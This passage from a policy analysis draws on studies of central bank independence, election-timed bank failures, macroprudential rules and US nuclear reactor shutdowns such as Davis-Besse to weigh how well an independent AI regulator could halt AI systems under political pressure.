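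The legal length of the term explained very little of this turnover. Cukierman and colleagues also compared governors' actual tenure with the legal term, but this added nothing to what turnover alone predicted. Governors who served out a short term were apparently in as weak a position as those whom ministers removed early from a long one.

Inflation also causes some of the turnover among central bank governors, because governments blame them for it. High inflation in one decade predicted more turnover in the next, and high turnover predicted more inflation, which Cukierman and colleagues call a vicious circle. After an accident, a government might similarly replace the head of an AI regulator for having missed the danger, and the successor might be less willing to resist the government.

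Low turnover among central bank governors does not prove independence either. Iceland changed its governor less often than any other rich country and had by far the highest inflation among them. Japan's finance ministry had strong influence over the central bank, but the ministry itself disliked inflation, and Japan did as well on inflation as West Germany. Similarly, a country with a cautious executive may not need an independent AI regulator, at least until voters elect a less cautious executive.

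### Whether independence was the cause

Cukierman and colleagues begin with a children's story in which Frog puts cookies in a box so that he and Toad will stop eating them. When Toad points out that they can open the box, Frog ties it with string and puts it on a high shelf, but Toad says they can climb a ladder. A legislature that makes a central bank independent can also reverse that decision, so it matters who would object to the reversal.

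Posen attributes both central bank independence and low inflation to lobbying by the financial sector. Banks tend to lose from inflation, and they have the access and expertise to lobby against it. He argues that where banks are united and influential, they help make the central bank independent and then defend it when it raises rates. If he is right, the law granting independence may do little by itself to lower inflation.

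He tested this by scoring each country's financial opposition to inflation as

F = U + R + S − P.

U is 1 if banks may combine several kinds of financial business, which gives the sector a common interest. R is 1 if the central bank does not supervise other banks, since supervision creates conflicts with them, and 0.5 if it shares the job. S is 1 for a federal state, where Posen thinks private groups have more influence on how officials carry out national policy. P is the probability that two randomly chosen legislators belong to different parties, and he takes a higher P as a sign that a national lobby will have less success.

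Across seventeen rich countries from the 1950s to the 1980s, those that scored higher on this measure by a typical amount (one standard deviation) tended to have a legal independence score 0.10 higher and inflation 1.3 percentage points lower. Once Posen accounted for this measure, legal independence no longer had a significant effect on inflation.

The score is rough. It describes the structure of banking and politics, not what bankers wanted or did, and federal states may have lower inflation for other reasons. Belgium had the highest score in the 1980s, yet Cukierman and colleagues ranked its central bank among the least independent by law.

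But if Posen is even partly right, an AI regulator has a problem, because it is hard to see which powerful industry would defend it. The companies that know most about AI would usually lose money from a halt. Insurers might support the regulator, as might banks and hospitals that fear cyberattacks, but many of them also use the models. Posen expected banks to be less loyal to a central bank that regulates them, and an AI regulator would have little to do with AI companies except regulate them.

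Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, looked for other explanations in a sample of 62 countries between 1973 and 1994. In a simple comparison of the 18 richest, an increase in the independence score from 0.2 to 0.7 was associated with inflation 3.7 points lower. When they controlled for eight other characteristics, including past inflation, government debt, political stability and openness to trade, the estimate fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. Countries that traded more and had less debt had lower inflation, whatever their central bank laws. Posen's score was also a poor predictor of inflation, and most of its earlier success seemed to come from 1960s data.

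Campillo and Miron concluded that "quick fixes", such as lengthening the governor's term, make little difference unless other conditions are right, but their test can't support a conclusion that strong. They estimated the effects of nine characteristics from 18 rich countries, so chance could have affected the results a lot. If an independent bank had kept inflation low before 1973, controlling for past inflation would also have hidden some of the bank's effect.

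Maurice Obstfeld made a similar point about debt in a published comment on their paper. A government with debt in its own currency gains if inflation reduces the value of that debt. An independent central bank makes that harder, which may discourage the government from borrowing so much. Low debt would then appear in the statistics to be the cause of something that independence had achieved. But Obstfeld doubted that this had happened in rich countries, where debts had risen steeply.

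Klomp and de Haan (2010), in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, combined 59 studies. They found significant evidence of publication bias, in which journals' preference for positive results can make an effect look larger than it is. They also found a genuine effect of independence on inflation. Another version of the paper adds that the result for OECD countries depends on the period studied and the index used. Iwasaki and Uegaki (2015), in *Central Bank Independence and Inflation in Transition Economies*, pooled 282 estimates and also found that greater independence was associated with lower inflation, both in former communist countries and elsewhere.

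Combining studies reduces random error but cannot remove a bias that most of them share. If few of them measured how much a country's public or its banks disliked inflation, the combined result will still attribute some of the effect of those attitudes to independence. Independence probably reduces inflation, but by less than the early comparisons suggested.

### Where reform helped most

An average can also hide large differences between countries. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) argues that a law making the central bank independent should do most good in countries where politicians face some restraints, but not strong ones. The law should matter little where courts, legislatures and voters already restrain politicians, because inflation is unlikely to be very high to begin with. Britain's was already low when the Bank of England became independent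 in 1998. The law should also matter little where nothing restrains politicians, because they can ignore it. Zimbabwe gave its central bank more independence in 1995, with low inflation as its only goal, but President Robert Mugabe later resorted to hyperinflation to pay the army and his supporters.

They tested this on 52 countries between 1972 and 2005, comparing inflation before and after reforms that strengthened the central bank's legal independence. They grouped the countries by a seven-point rating of the limits on executive power. Among the 40 countries that reformed, inflation fell in the middle group by the equivalent of a drop from 30 per cent to about 15. It did not fall in the countries with the strongest limits on the executive.

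The evidence for the least constrained countries is weaker. There were only eight of them, and in some tests inflation fell there too. Acemoglu and colleagues also warn that these are correlations, because governments often adopted independence as part of a larger plan to reduce inflation. Argentina, for example, pegged its currency to the dollar shortly before its reform, and inflation in Bolivia and Chile was already falling.

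Reform did little in the most constrained group, which includes most rich democracies, because those countries already had moderate inflation. Nobody yet knows whether their governments would order justified halts to AI systems without an independent regulator. If they tend to wait too long, a regulator would have more room to improve on their decisions than central bank reform had to improve on inflation.

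Acemoglu and colleagues also describe a "seesaw effect", in which politicians may turn to another way of rewarding supporters when a reform takes one away. Colombia made its central bank independent in 1991, and inflation fell. A few years later President Ernesto Samper, facing impeachment over drug money in his campaign, could not use cheap central bank credit to win support, as an earlier president had done in the 1970s. Instead, government spending rose, partly through large pay increases for public employees. Across the middle group, spending tended to rise after reform, although this result was less robust than the one for inflation.

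In their model, the replacement can be so wasteful that both the public and the favoured group end up worse off. A government that could not stop an AI regulator from halting a model might still help the developer in other ways, such as protecting it from lawsuits or cutting the budget for the tests that a halt depends on. A legislature that gives an independent regulator the power to halt models but leaves decisions like these to the executive may get less protection than it expects.

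More recent evidence also suggests that the wider political system matters. *What matters for central banks?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a study of 37 advanced economies during the Great Moderation, a period of decades of economic calm. The overall quality of a country's institutions was consistently linked to low and stable inflation, while central bank independence had no significant effect. When inflation returned in 2022, the main predictor of a country's inflation was how much it imported from Russia, probably because of gas. Hanretty and Koop likewise found that, for other regulators, the rule of law mattered more than the statute.

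The study may have found no effect partly because central bank independence had become common. Romelli's *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design* describes five decades of reforms that generally gave central banks more independence from the executive. If most of the 37 countries had already made such reforms, the study had few politically controlled banks for comparison, and is better evidence about the effects of small differences in independence than about the effect of having none.

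### Pressure on banks that are independent by law

Politicians can influence a central bank without changing the law. Cukierman and colleagues suggest that a government may appoint a governor known for independence and then use up that reputation, as they think happened to Arthur Burns at the Federal Reserve in the 1970s. President Nixon wanted Burns to keep monetary policy loose before the 1972 election. The economist Thomas Drechsel later used records of presidents' contacts with Fed officials to estimate the effects of such pressure, and found that it raised prices persistently without raising output. A president could use the same tactic with AI by appointing a respected safety researcher and then pressing them to approve a model.

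The economist Carola Binder studied reports of political pressure on 118 central banks between 2010 and 2018. She found that legal independence did not stop politicians from pressuring the banks, and that they nearly always wanted looser monetary policy. This fits the idea that elected leaders tend to delay, although her data would miss any pressure that the reports' analysts did not hear about.

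In 2007, the Congressional Research Service noted that Cukierman and colleagues' index gave the Fed a lower score because the president could dismiss its chair, but the Service thought this was unlikely ever to happen. In 2025, President Trump, who wanted lower interest rates, tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor.

Acemoglu and colleagues listed Turkey among the countries where inflation fell sharply when the central bank became independent. But a referendum in 2017 concentrated power in the presidency, and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who maintained that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed three central bank governors in less than two years. He dismissed the third, Naci Ağbal, in March 2021, two days after Ağbal raised the main interest rate from 17 to 19 per cent.

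The bank began cutting rates that September under Ağbal's successor, although inflation was already close to 20 per cent. By the autumn of 2022 the official figure was above 80 per cent. Energy prices were rising everywhere, but euro area inflation peaked at under 11 per cent. Erdoğan changed course only after winning re-election in May 2023, appointing a new governor who raised rates steeply.

Turkey's experience includes most of what people fear about letting politicians control whether an AI system is halted. An official made an unpopular decision and lost the job within days, the successor did the opposite, and the correction came only after an election. It also suggests that an independent body can lose its protection when a president becomes more powerful, which is when people may need it most. Still, one country cannot settle the argument, and Erdoğan may have sincerely believed in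 his theory.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The finding about turnover probably also applies to AI regulators. An official who expects to lose the job within a year or two has little reason to confront a large company, even if the law makes the office independent. To judge whether its regulator is independent in practice, a legislature could start by checking how long past heads stayed and what they decided just before they left.

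Other lessons from central banking are harder to apply, because a central bank has a measurable target and an AI regulator does not. Statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, so legislators can see when the bank has missed its goal. Acemoglu and colleagues chose to study central banks partly for this reason. An AI regulator could use scores on tests of whether a model helps people build weapons, but those scores measure what a model can do, not how much harm it is likely to cause. Developers might also train their models to do well on the tests. Without a clear target, it is difficult to tell a brave regulator from a careless one, which makes it harder to justify protecting regulators from dismissal.

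Central banks also get frequent feedback, because they usually set interest rates several times a year and can compare their forecasts with what happened. An AI regulator might order only a few halts in a decade and never learn what the halted systems would have done. It could learn more by continuing to test a system during a suspension and publishing whatever it safely could. The tests would show whether the danger it feared was real, but not whether anyone would have been harmed.

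A central bank can also put a rate rise into effect by itself, because it controls the terms on which it lends to other banks. An order to halt an AI system takes effect only if the company obeys or a court forces it to. An AI regulator with the same legal protection as a central bank would still have less power and would depend more on the rest of the government to enforce its decisions.

Finally, a central bank can raise rates by a quarter of a percentage point and reverse the move a few weeks later if it was a mistake. Some people will have lost money or jobs in the meantime, but the damage from one small step is limited. Fully withdrawing an AI system is a much bigger step, and the developer may lose customers for good even if the regulator changes its mind within a month.

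An AI regulator could take smaller steps than a full halt by limiting the number of users, turning off a dangerous feature or delaying a release by a few weeks. A mistaken decision would then do less harm, and perhaps officials would find it easier to act before the evidence was conclusive. If the developer planned to publish the model's files, only the delay would work, since nobody could recall the copies after publication.

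## Closing banks and restraining credit before elections

Closing a failing bank resembles halting an AI system more closely than raising interest rates does. A regulator orders one business to stop, and its shareholders, staff, borrowers and uninsured depositors lose out immediately. Many of them live and vote near the bank. If the regulator waits, the bank may keep losing money, but the extra loss is spread thinly across taxpayers or the banks that fund deposit insurance.

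Thousands of banks have also failed, so economists can check whether regulators close fewer of them just before elections. They can run a similar check on the rules that restrain lending during a boom, which are unpopular for much the same reason.

### Failing banks that stayed open until after the vote

*The Politics of Bank Failures* (Brown and Dinç, 2005) covers large private banks in 21 emerging markets in the 1990s. About a quarter of the banks failed within seven years. Brown and Dinç found that governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or withdraw its licence before an election than after one, even after accounting for the state of the economy and of each bank. *Elections, political competition and bank failure* (Liu and Ngo, 2014) puts the reduction at about 70 per cent in the year before an election.

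That is a very large effect, but the sample contained only 164 banks, of which 40 failed, or about two per country. A few closures at different times could have changed the estimate a good deal. Corruption may also be a bigger problem in these countries than in those where companies build frontier models.

Imai (2009), in *Political Influence and Declarations of Bank Insolvency in Japan*, found signs of delay in a rich country too. Between 1999 and 2002, Japan's regulators had to deal with insolvent banks before the country ended its blanket guarantee of bank deposits. They tended to take longer to declare a bank insolvent in prefectures that supported senior politicians of the ruling party.

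Imai compared prefectures, not periods before and after elections. The same national law covered every prefecture, so it cannot explain the difference. But prefectures do not acquire powerful politicians at random. Imai controlled for many features of the banks and prefectures, but prefectures that kept re-electing the same politicians may have differed in other ways that gave regulators a legitimate reason to be lenient.

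### Why fixed election dates help

A prime minister who can choose the election date will probably choose a time when the economy is doing well and few banks are failing. A researcher would then find fewer bank failures before elections even if no politician had ever pressured a regulator.

American governors cannot choose when to hold elections, because the law fixes the dates. States also vote in different years, and some have switched from two-year to four-year terms. Researchers can therefore compare banks in states that are about to vote with banks in states that are not, in the same year and the same national economy.

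Liu and Ngo studied 22,230 American commercial banks between 1976 and 2010, of which 1,966 failed. For each quarter, they estimated the chance that a surviving bank would fail, allowing for its capital, profits and bad loans and for the state's economy. State-chartered banks, whose regulators answer to state government, were about 45 per cent less likely to fail in the year before a governor's election.

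Their simple counts go back to 1934 and include savings institutions and federally chartered banks.

| Failures, 1934–2012 | Year before a governor's election | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis years (1986–1992 and 2007–2010) | 705 | 577 |
| All other years | 236 | 386 |
| *of which closed outright* | 154 | 339 |
| *of which kept going with help from the deposit insurer* | 82 | 47 |

Outside the crises, 39 per cent fewer banks failed before elections than after. But rescues were more common before elections, which resembles the "seesaw effect" that Acemoglu and colleagues described in their work on central bank reforms.

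In crisis years the pattern reverses, and more banks fail before elections. Liu and Ngo argue that governors have less reason to delay a local failure when they can blame it on a national crisis. They also argue that the worst of the crises happened to fall shortly before elections. After adjusting for the year and each state's economy, they found a large pre-election drop in failures in crisis years too. But without the adjustments for the state's economy, the overall effect was small and could easily have been chance. Their conclusion therefore depends on having made the right adjustments.

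The 45 per cent figure is also imprecise. It narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, and other methods gave reductions of 20 to 65 per cent, most of them clearly significant.

Liu and Ngo also tested federally chartered banks. Governors have no power over those banks' regulators, so a governor's election should not affect when these banks fail. The effect was not statistically significant, which Liu and Ngo took as support for their explanation. But the estimated drop in failures was around 40 per cent, nearly as large as for state banks, and was less certain mainly because there were fewer federal banks. The test therefore does little to show that governors were responsible. Most states elect their governor on the same day as members of Congress, who may also have been protecting local banks.

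Fixed election dates also don't rule out that banks really are safer before elections. In *Election cycles and systemic risk*, Kladakis and Skouralis studied 147 national elections in 22 mostly rich countries between 2000 and 2023, and found that the risk of a wider banking collapse was lower before elections held at the end of a full term, and higher during and after elections. If governments stimulate the economy before a vote, some weak banks may survive a little longer without any favours from a regulator.

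One of Liu and Ngo's results is harder to explain in this way. The pre-election drop was detectable only in states where the governor's party also controlled both chambers of the legislature. In those states banks failed more often at other times, which suggests that officials postponed failures rather than preventing them. Elsewhere, opponents in the legislature may have been able to expose or block favours to banks. If so, divided government already provides some of the protection people hope to get from an independent regulator, and the case for such a regulator is strongest where one party controls both the executive and the legislature.

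### A law that required closure

After hundreds of savings institutions collapsed in the 1980s, Congress tried to take away regulators' discretion to wait. Under a 1991 law, penalties on a bank increase as its capital falls, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, must put the bank into receivership if its capital falls below 2 per cent of its assets.

The law doesn't seem to have reduced delay before elections. Liu and Ngo estimated that bank failures fell by roughly half in the year before an election, both before and after the law. They blame politicians, and give the example of AmTrust, a savings institution in Cleveland.

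In November 2008, regulators ordered AmTrust to raise more capital by the end of the year. It did not, and in January 2009 the FDIC tried to seize and sell it. A local congressman and the mayor of Cleveland persuaded the Treasury and the White House to stop the FDIC, which took over AmTrust that December. The failure cost the insurance fund $2 billion, though the fund would have lost some of that money even if the FDIC had seized AmTrust in January.

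AmTrust does not fit the electoral pattern, because regulators closed it in the year before Ohio's November 2010 election for governor, when closures are supposed to be rare. Politicians evidently protect banks at other times too. Studies that look only for a dip in closures before elections will miss this kind of interference and may understate its extent.

Some proposals for AI would also require a halt once a model crosses a defined threshold. The American experience with banks suggests that such a rule would not guarantee a halt, because politicians can still pressure the people who must apply it.

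### Restraint during a boom

Since the 2008 financial crisis, many governments have used rules meant to protect the whole financial system, not just individual banks. For example, a regulator may make banks hold more capital against mortgages when house prices are rising fast. This makes loans more expensive or harder to get while borrowers, builders and banks are all doing well. The benefit comes later, when a crash is milder or doesn't happen.

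*Electoral Cycles in Macroprudential Regulation* (Müller, 2023) compares changes in such regulation with the dates of 221 elections in 58 countries from 2000 to 2014. Rules on mortgages and consumer loans were looser before elections, especially when the economy was growing. In Müller's 2019 working paper, countries tightened capital requirements for these loans by an average of 0.011 index points per quarter. In the quarter before an election, the change was about 0.029 points lower than otherwise expected, more than enough to cancel the usual tightening. The effect was more than twice as large during credit booms, when the rules are most needed.

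Regulators did not usually relax the rules before an election. They simply failed to tighten them.

Müller also found that the effect was more than twice as large before scheduled elections as before early ones, so leaders calling elections in good economic times do not explain it. The effect was ten times as large before close elections as before others. Liu and Ngo, by contrast, found no clear sign that close races made governors more protective of banks.

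The evidence is thinner than the number of countries suggests. Müller counted only 51 changes in these capital requirements, and no tightening fell in the quarter before an election. Those quarters make up about 6 per cent of the sample, so about three changes would be expected in them if elections had no influence. Much of the result therefore depends on the absence of about three events. When Müller tried a thousand sets of invented election dates, fewer than 1 per cent gave as strong a result, so a result like this would be unusual by chance, though still possible.

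In *Electoral Cycles in Macroprudential Regulation*, Gáspár, Sandström and colleagues (2025) repeated Müller's analysis. They reproduced the results, which held up under different statistical methods, but the effect vanished when they added newer data. They suggest that the original finding came from rather limited variation in the rules.

Politicians or regulators may have changed their behaviour as the rules became more familiar, or there may never have been much of an effect. Müller's finding is now much weaker evidence than the evidence from bank closures, which involve far more decisions.

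If the effect was real, it may have done more lasting damage than closing a bank late. Müller found no clear sign that regulators caught up after the election, although the estimates are uncertain. An insolvent bank eventually runs out of money and somebody has to act, but nothing forces a regulator to restrain a credit boom until the crash, when it is too late. A dangerous AI system that is working well for its customers is more like the boom.

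### Whether independent supervisors behave differently

Liu and Ngo conclude that bank regulators may need the same kind of independence as central banks. But they did not measure how independent the regulators were. Their comparison of state and federal banks cannot replace such a measure, because the main regulator of nationally chartered banks is part of the Treasury and so is not independent of politicians either.

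Müller tested independence directly and found that the effect of elections on mortgage and consumer credit rules disappeared in countries where a survey classed bank supervisors as politically independent. Supporters of an independent AI regulator would hope for this result, but the difference was significant only at the 15 per cent level, which most economists would not accept as good evidence. Another weakness is that the survey asked about the supervisors of individual banks, who do not always set the rules that Müller studied.

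He also found that the effect was larger where the head of the central bank had once worked at the finance ministry. A legislature that wants an AI regulator to resist ministers might therefore consider where the regulator's head used to work, as well as the rules on dismissal.

Where central banks set the credit rules, their independence made no clear difference to how much elections affected those rules. Yet in the same group of countries, independent central banks resisted loosening monetary policy before elections, while less independent ones tended to give in.

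Müller suggests that the reason is how easily people can see whom each policy hurts. A limit on mortgages is aimed at home buyers, who know whom to blame, while an interest rate rise affects everyone who borrows, and any harm to home buyers is a side effect. Governments can also undo a credit rule more easily. Just before an election in 2007, at the height of Ireland's housing boom, the government promised to cut a tax on first-time buyers. Eight weeks before Germany's 2017 election, parliament blocked a power that would have let the regulator limit household loans by income.

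The losers from an order to halt one company's AI model are even easier to identify than the losers from a mortgage rule. If Müller is right, the success of independent central banks against inflation is a poor guide to how well an independent AI regulator would withstand pressure.

Legislators also put pressure on regulators, and for-cause protection against dismissal by a president does not stop them. In 1987, five US senators intervened in a federal investigation of Lincoln Savings and Loan, whose chairman had given them $1.3 million in political contributions. Lincoln collapsed two years later, costing the government more than $3 billion.

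### Committees that include the finance minister

The most awkward evidence for supporters of independence concerns the countercyclical capital buffer. This is extra capital that a country can require all its banks to hold during a boom so that they can absorb losses and keep lending in a downturn. International banking standards let each country decide when to use it.

Edge and Liang (2020), in *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, asked which institutions used the capital buffer between 2015 and 2019. They studied 54 countries and allowed for credit growth, the strength of the economy and the cost of the last banking crisis. Only 14 countries had used the buffer by 2019.

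| Who sets the buffer | Number of countries | Estimated chance that the buffer is in use |
|---|---|---|
| A financial stability committee, or the finance ministry or government | 6 | 33–50% |
| The central bank | 34 | 14–18% |
| A separate bank regulator | 15 | 13% |

Financial stability committees bring together several agencies, usually including the central bank, the bank regulator and the finance ministry. The finance ministry sits on 40 of the 47 committees Edge and Liang identified and chairs 25 of them. So the bodies that used this unpopular power most were often committees on which elected politicians had a vote, or ministries they ran. The published version, *Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2022), reports the same pattern.

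Müller's results partly support this. The effect of elections on credit rules disappeared in countries whose committee could implement policies itself, but not in those where it could only advise. This is possibly because a minister who has taken part in a decision finds it harder to attack the decision later or undo it with a tax cut.

Edge and Liang offer a less political explanation. A committee or ministry given a new power must set up a process for using it, with regular reviews and someone accountable for the outcome. A bank regulator that adds the buffer to its existing work may keep focusing on individual banks. If Edge and Liang are right, an AI regulator might do better under a law requiring it to decide at fixed intervals whether each leading model should stay in use, and to publish its reasons. Such a law would also make it harder for the regulator to avoid a decision by doing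 nothing.

Committee size also mattered. Edge and Liang estimated that a well-designed committee of two agencies had a 50 per cent chance of using the buffer, compared with 12 per cent for one of five. Sah and Stiglitz's arithmetic would give roughly the same result if each agency can in practice block a decision.

These results do not show that ministers are braver than independent officials. Only six countries are in the first group, and they chose their own arrangements. In earlier work, Edge and Liang found that countries seemed to choose for political reasons, such as to give the policy more legitimacy or to keep an already strong central bank from becoming stronger. A government that wanted to use the buffer may have been more willing to take responsibility for it. Edge and Liang did not check whether ministers delayed before elections. Requiring a small buffer that banks have a year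 to build is also a much easier decision than closing a bank.

Edge and Liang also did not judge whether using the buffer was right. Similarly, the closure studies show that fewer banks fail before elections, but not how many of the banks that stayed open later recovered, or whether regulators closed some sound banks after the vote. Without that information, nobody can say whether independence would reduce missed halts by more than it increased wrongful ones.

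Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth (2020) studied how supervisors' independence relates to bank stability, but stability is only an indirect measure of whether a supervisor will close a failing bank. A country may have stable banks because its supervisor is firm, or because its economy is strong and the supervisor has never had to make an unpopular decision. A better test would track failing banks across several elections, before and after a reform that protected their supervisor from dismissal and instructions, and compare them with failing banks in places where the law didn't change.

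## Nuclear safety regulators and reactor shutdowns

Shutting down a nuclear reactor is more like halting an AI system than closing a bank is. Regulators fear an accident that is very unlikely but could be enormous, so they have to act on evidence of what might happen. The reactor's owner loses money from the first day of a shutdown, and customers may pay more for electricity.

### Separating safety from promotion

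Until 1975 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. In *Three Mile Island* (2004), the historian J. Samuel Walker recounts that the AEC, its overseers in Congress and the industry long resisted splitting the two jobs because they feared an independent regulator would be too strict. By 1973 nuclear power drew so much criticism that they changed their minds. Industry representatives hoped a separate regulator would win public confidence and license new plants faster. President Nixon proposed the split that June, mainly to reorganise energy programmes during an energy crisis. The House approved it by 355 to 24, and the new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), opened in January 1975.

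Some of the support for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the best-known independent safety regulator, came from people who wanted more reactors. Posen argued that central banks stay independent where a powerful industry wants them independent, and the nuclear industry wanted the NRC, at least at first. AI companies might come to want a regulator for the same reason if the public stopped trusting them.

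The law gave the NRC five commissioners with staggered terms, no more than three of them from one party. Until President Trump dismissed one in 2025, the general understanding was that a president could not remove them at will. But nearly all of the roughly 2,000 staff came from the AEC, and one critic complained that Congress was leaving power with people who had performed badly. The first chairman, William Anders, promised to be an umpire and not a cheerleader. In April 1975 the NRC infuriated the industry by postponing a decision on reprocessing spent fuel. After the industry complained, the NRC agreed that November to move faster, and an environmental lawyer concluded that it was no more willing to fight than the AEC had been.

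Other countries later accepted the same principle. According to the IAEA (2024), the UN's nuclear agency, governments drew up the Convention on Nuclear Safety after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and it took effect in October 1996. Article 8 requires each country to give its regulator enough authority, competence, money and staff. It also requires "an effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy.

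Article 8 has no rule on fixed terms, dismissal or instructions from ministers. A country can therefore comply even if its prime minister can fire the regulator at will, as long as the regulator is separate from the bodies that promote nuclear energy. *Independence in Regulatory Decision Making* (2003), by the IAEA advisory group INSAG, goes further. It recommends writing the principles of independence into law and then using systematic quality management to check that the regulator's decisions follow them.

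Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires countries to keep the regulation of nuclear energy effectively separate from its promotion. By that standard, the US government's AI testing centre should not be run by the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry.

### The missing cross-country evidence

No statistical study seems good enough to show whether countries with independent nuclear regulators shut down more reactors or have safer ones. Such a study would be hard to do because only about thirty countries run reactors, serious accidents are very rare, and most of these countries have signed the Convention, so their laws are similar. Counting shutdowns would also mislead, because a strict regulator may need to order few of them if owners fix problems early.

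The closest thing to a comparison is GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. It describes how four countries dealt with cracking in one component, the metal tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel. In the United States, the NRC knew for more than two decades that the tubes could crack, but thought the danger was low. France ordered extensive inspections every time a reactor refuelled. Japan replaced the most vulnerable lids before anyone found cracks in them. France and Sweden also installed better leak detectors.

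The NRC was formally more independent than the French or the Japanese regulator. France's was part of the government until 2006, and Japan's belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The example isn't conclusive, because it covers only one component and the French and Japanese owners may have had their own reasons to be careful. Still, it counts against the expectation that the most independent regulator will be the strictest.

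### Shutdowns within a week

On 13 March 1979 the NRC ordered five reactors in the eastern United States to shut down because their pipes might break in an earthquake. The designers had used a computer program that let earthquake forces in opposite directions cancel each other out. Denton (1979), the NRC's director of reactor regulation, concluded that an earthquake might damage so many pipes that the backup safety systems would fail too.

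The NRC took more than four months to understand the problem, then ordered shutdowns within five days. A chronology that the NRC (1979) sent to Congress begins in October 1978, when the designers told the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania about an error in a hand calculation. Over the next two months the plant's owner reported a fault, withdrew the report and then declared the matter fixed, while an NRC inspector kept telephoning for details. The owner explained the real cause on 8 March. NRC staff spent the weekend at the designers' offices, and the NRC issued the orders on Tuesday, 13 March. The owner of the Surry 1 reactor in Virginia had 48 hours to shut it down and 20 days to respond or ask for a hearing.

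The loss of electricity came at a bad time because the revolution in Iran had disrupted the world's oil supply. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing three days later, published as *Nuclear powerplant shutdowns* (US Senate, 1979). The NRC also had to answer a telegram that a company president in Maine had sent to President Carter. Witnesses for the designers told Congress that the plants could have kept running at lower power, with monitoring for earthquakes, or with more staff on duty. The NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, replied that lower power would not reduce the stress on the pipes, that nobody could forecast earthquakes accurately, and that extra staff were of doubtful use.

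Hendrie also had a legal reason not to discuss the merits of the case with politicians. Under a line of rulings that began with *Pillsbury v. FTC* in 1966, a court could send a case back to an agency if pressure from Congress had influenced the decision. The NRC's court-like procedure therefore gave the commissioners some protection from such pressure, in addition to their fixed terms. An AI regulator could have similar protection if the law treated each halt as a case to decide on the evidence, with the developer as a party.

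Devanney doubts that the 1979 shutdown was worth it. In *without regard to economic and social*, he estimates that it cost Americans at least $350 million in extra oil, and he argues that the pipes were in danger only if an earthquake as large as the largest on record in their region hit the plants. His figure is probably too high, since it counts the output of all five reactors and one of them was already closed for repairs. He also quotes Hendrie, without giving a source, as saying that the NRC had not tried to calculate the cost. If so, the NRC never checked whether the shutdown did more good than harm, and the shutdown may have been a wrongful halt.

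NRC staff expected the reactors to restart between late April and early June at the earliest. Fifteen days after the shutdown orders, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down, which made it much harder to argue for reopening plants with suspect pipes. Nobody can tell how long the orders would have stayed in force without the accident.

The NRC acted almost as fast in 1987. On 24 March it heard that operators were sleeping in the control room at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and on 31 March it ordered the one running reactor to shut down within 36 hours. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) describes sleeping and inattention over at least five months, which managers either knew about or should have noticed. The plant stayed closed for two years, until the commissioners voted 3–0 to let it reopen, as the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*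 reported.

Peach Bottom was an easier test of the NRC's independence than 1979, because few politicians would want to defend sleeping operators. The Union of Concerned Scientists complains in *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* that the NRC was far more lenient in 2007, when security guards fell asleep at the same plant. Some of the difference may be because they were guards rather than reactor operators.

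### The order that the NRC dropped

The NRC's commissioners were no easier to dismiss in 2001, when the agency drafted a shutdown order and then abandoned it. The danger was cracking in the same type of tube that had worried France and Japan. If a crack went all the way round a tube, the pressure inside the reactor could eject the tube and let the cooling water drain out. Early that year operators found cracks of this kind at a plant in South Carolina. In August the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect the tubes by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait.

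An inspection required shutting down the reactor. By late November, only FirstEnergy had not agreed to an inspection date the NRC would accept. It wanted to keep its Davis-Besse plant in Ohio running until its planned refueling at the end of March.

All six other reactors of the same make had cracked tubes, so the NRC's staff expected cracks at Davis-Besse too. They drafted an order to shut the reactor down by 31 December, the agency's lawyers raised no objection, and the draft went to the commissioners on 21 November. Six days later a senior NRC manager called FirstEnergy's president to ask what the company could do to avoid the order. FirstEnergy offered to shut down on 16 February, to run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler until then, and to take a few other precautions.

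*NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, a 2002 investigation by the NRC's Inspector General, describes how a manager then asked a group of staff to choose between FirstEnergy's offer and the order. Three of them chose the order. The manager next asked only whether they expected a tube ejection or another serious event before 16 February. Everyone agreed that this was unlikely, and the NRC accepted the offer.

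The second question made a shutdown much harder to justify. The NRC could close a plant whenever it lacked "reasonable assurance" of safety, and someone can lack that assurance while still thinking an accident is unlikely. In effect, the staff had applied a stricter standard for a shutdown in the second vote than in the first.

After the reactor shut down in February, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through the six-inch steel lid. Only a thin stainless steel lining was holding back the cooling water, and GAO reports that the lining had begun to bulge. The plant stayed closed for two years. The NRC fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, according to the NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*.

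The Inspector General concluded that a desire to save FirstEnergy money was a major reason for the delay. The staff also seemed to have informally required absolute proof of a safety problem before closing a plant. GAO calls this a Catch-22, because only an inspection could provide the proof, and the inspection required a shutdown.

The NRC had not always demanded so much. In 1979 it inferred the danger at Surry from a mistake discovered at Beaver Valley. In July 1983 the commissioners ordered five reactors to close within 30 days for inspection after hearing that at least 11 others had cracked pipes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel orders 5 A-reactors shut for faults in pipes*.

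The commissioners had the same legal protection in 2001, but since the early 1990s deregulation had shifted more of the cost of a forced shutdown from customers to shareholders, and the NRC had made it a goal to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry. Some staff also worried about defending the order in court. That fear was misplaced. FirstEnergy's president told the Inspector General that he would have closed the plant after a phone call.

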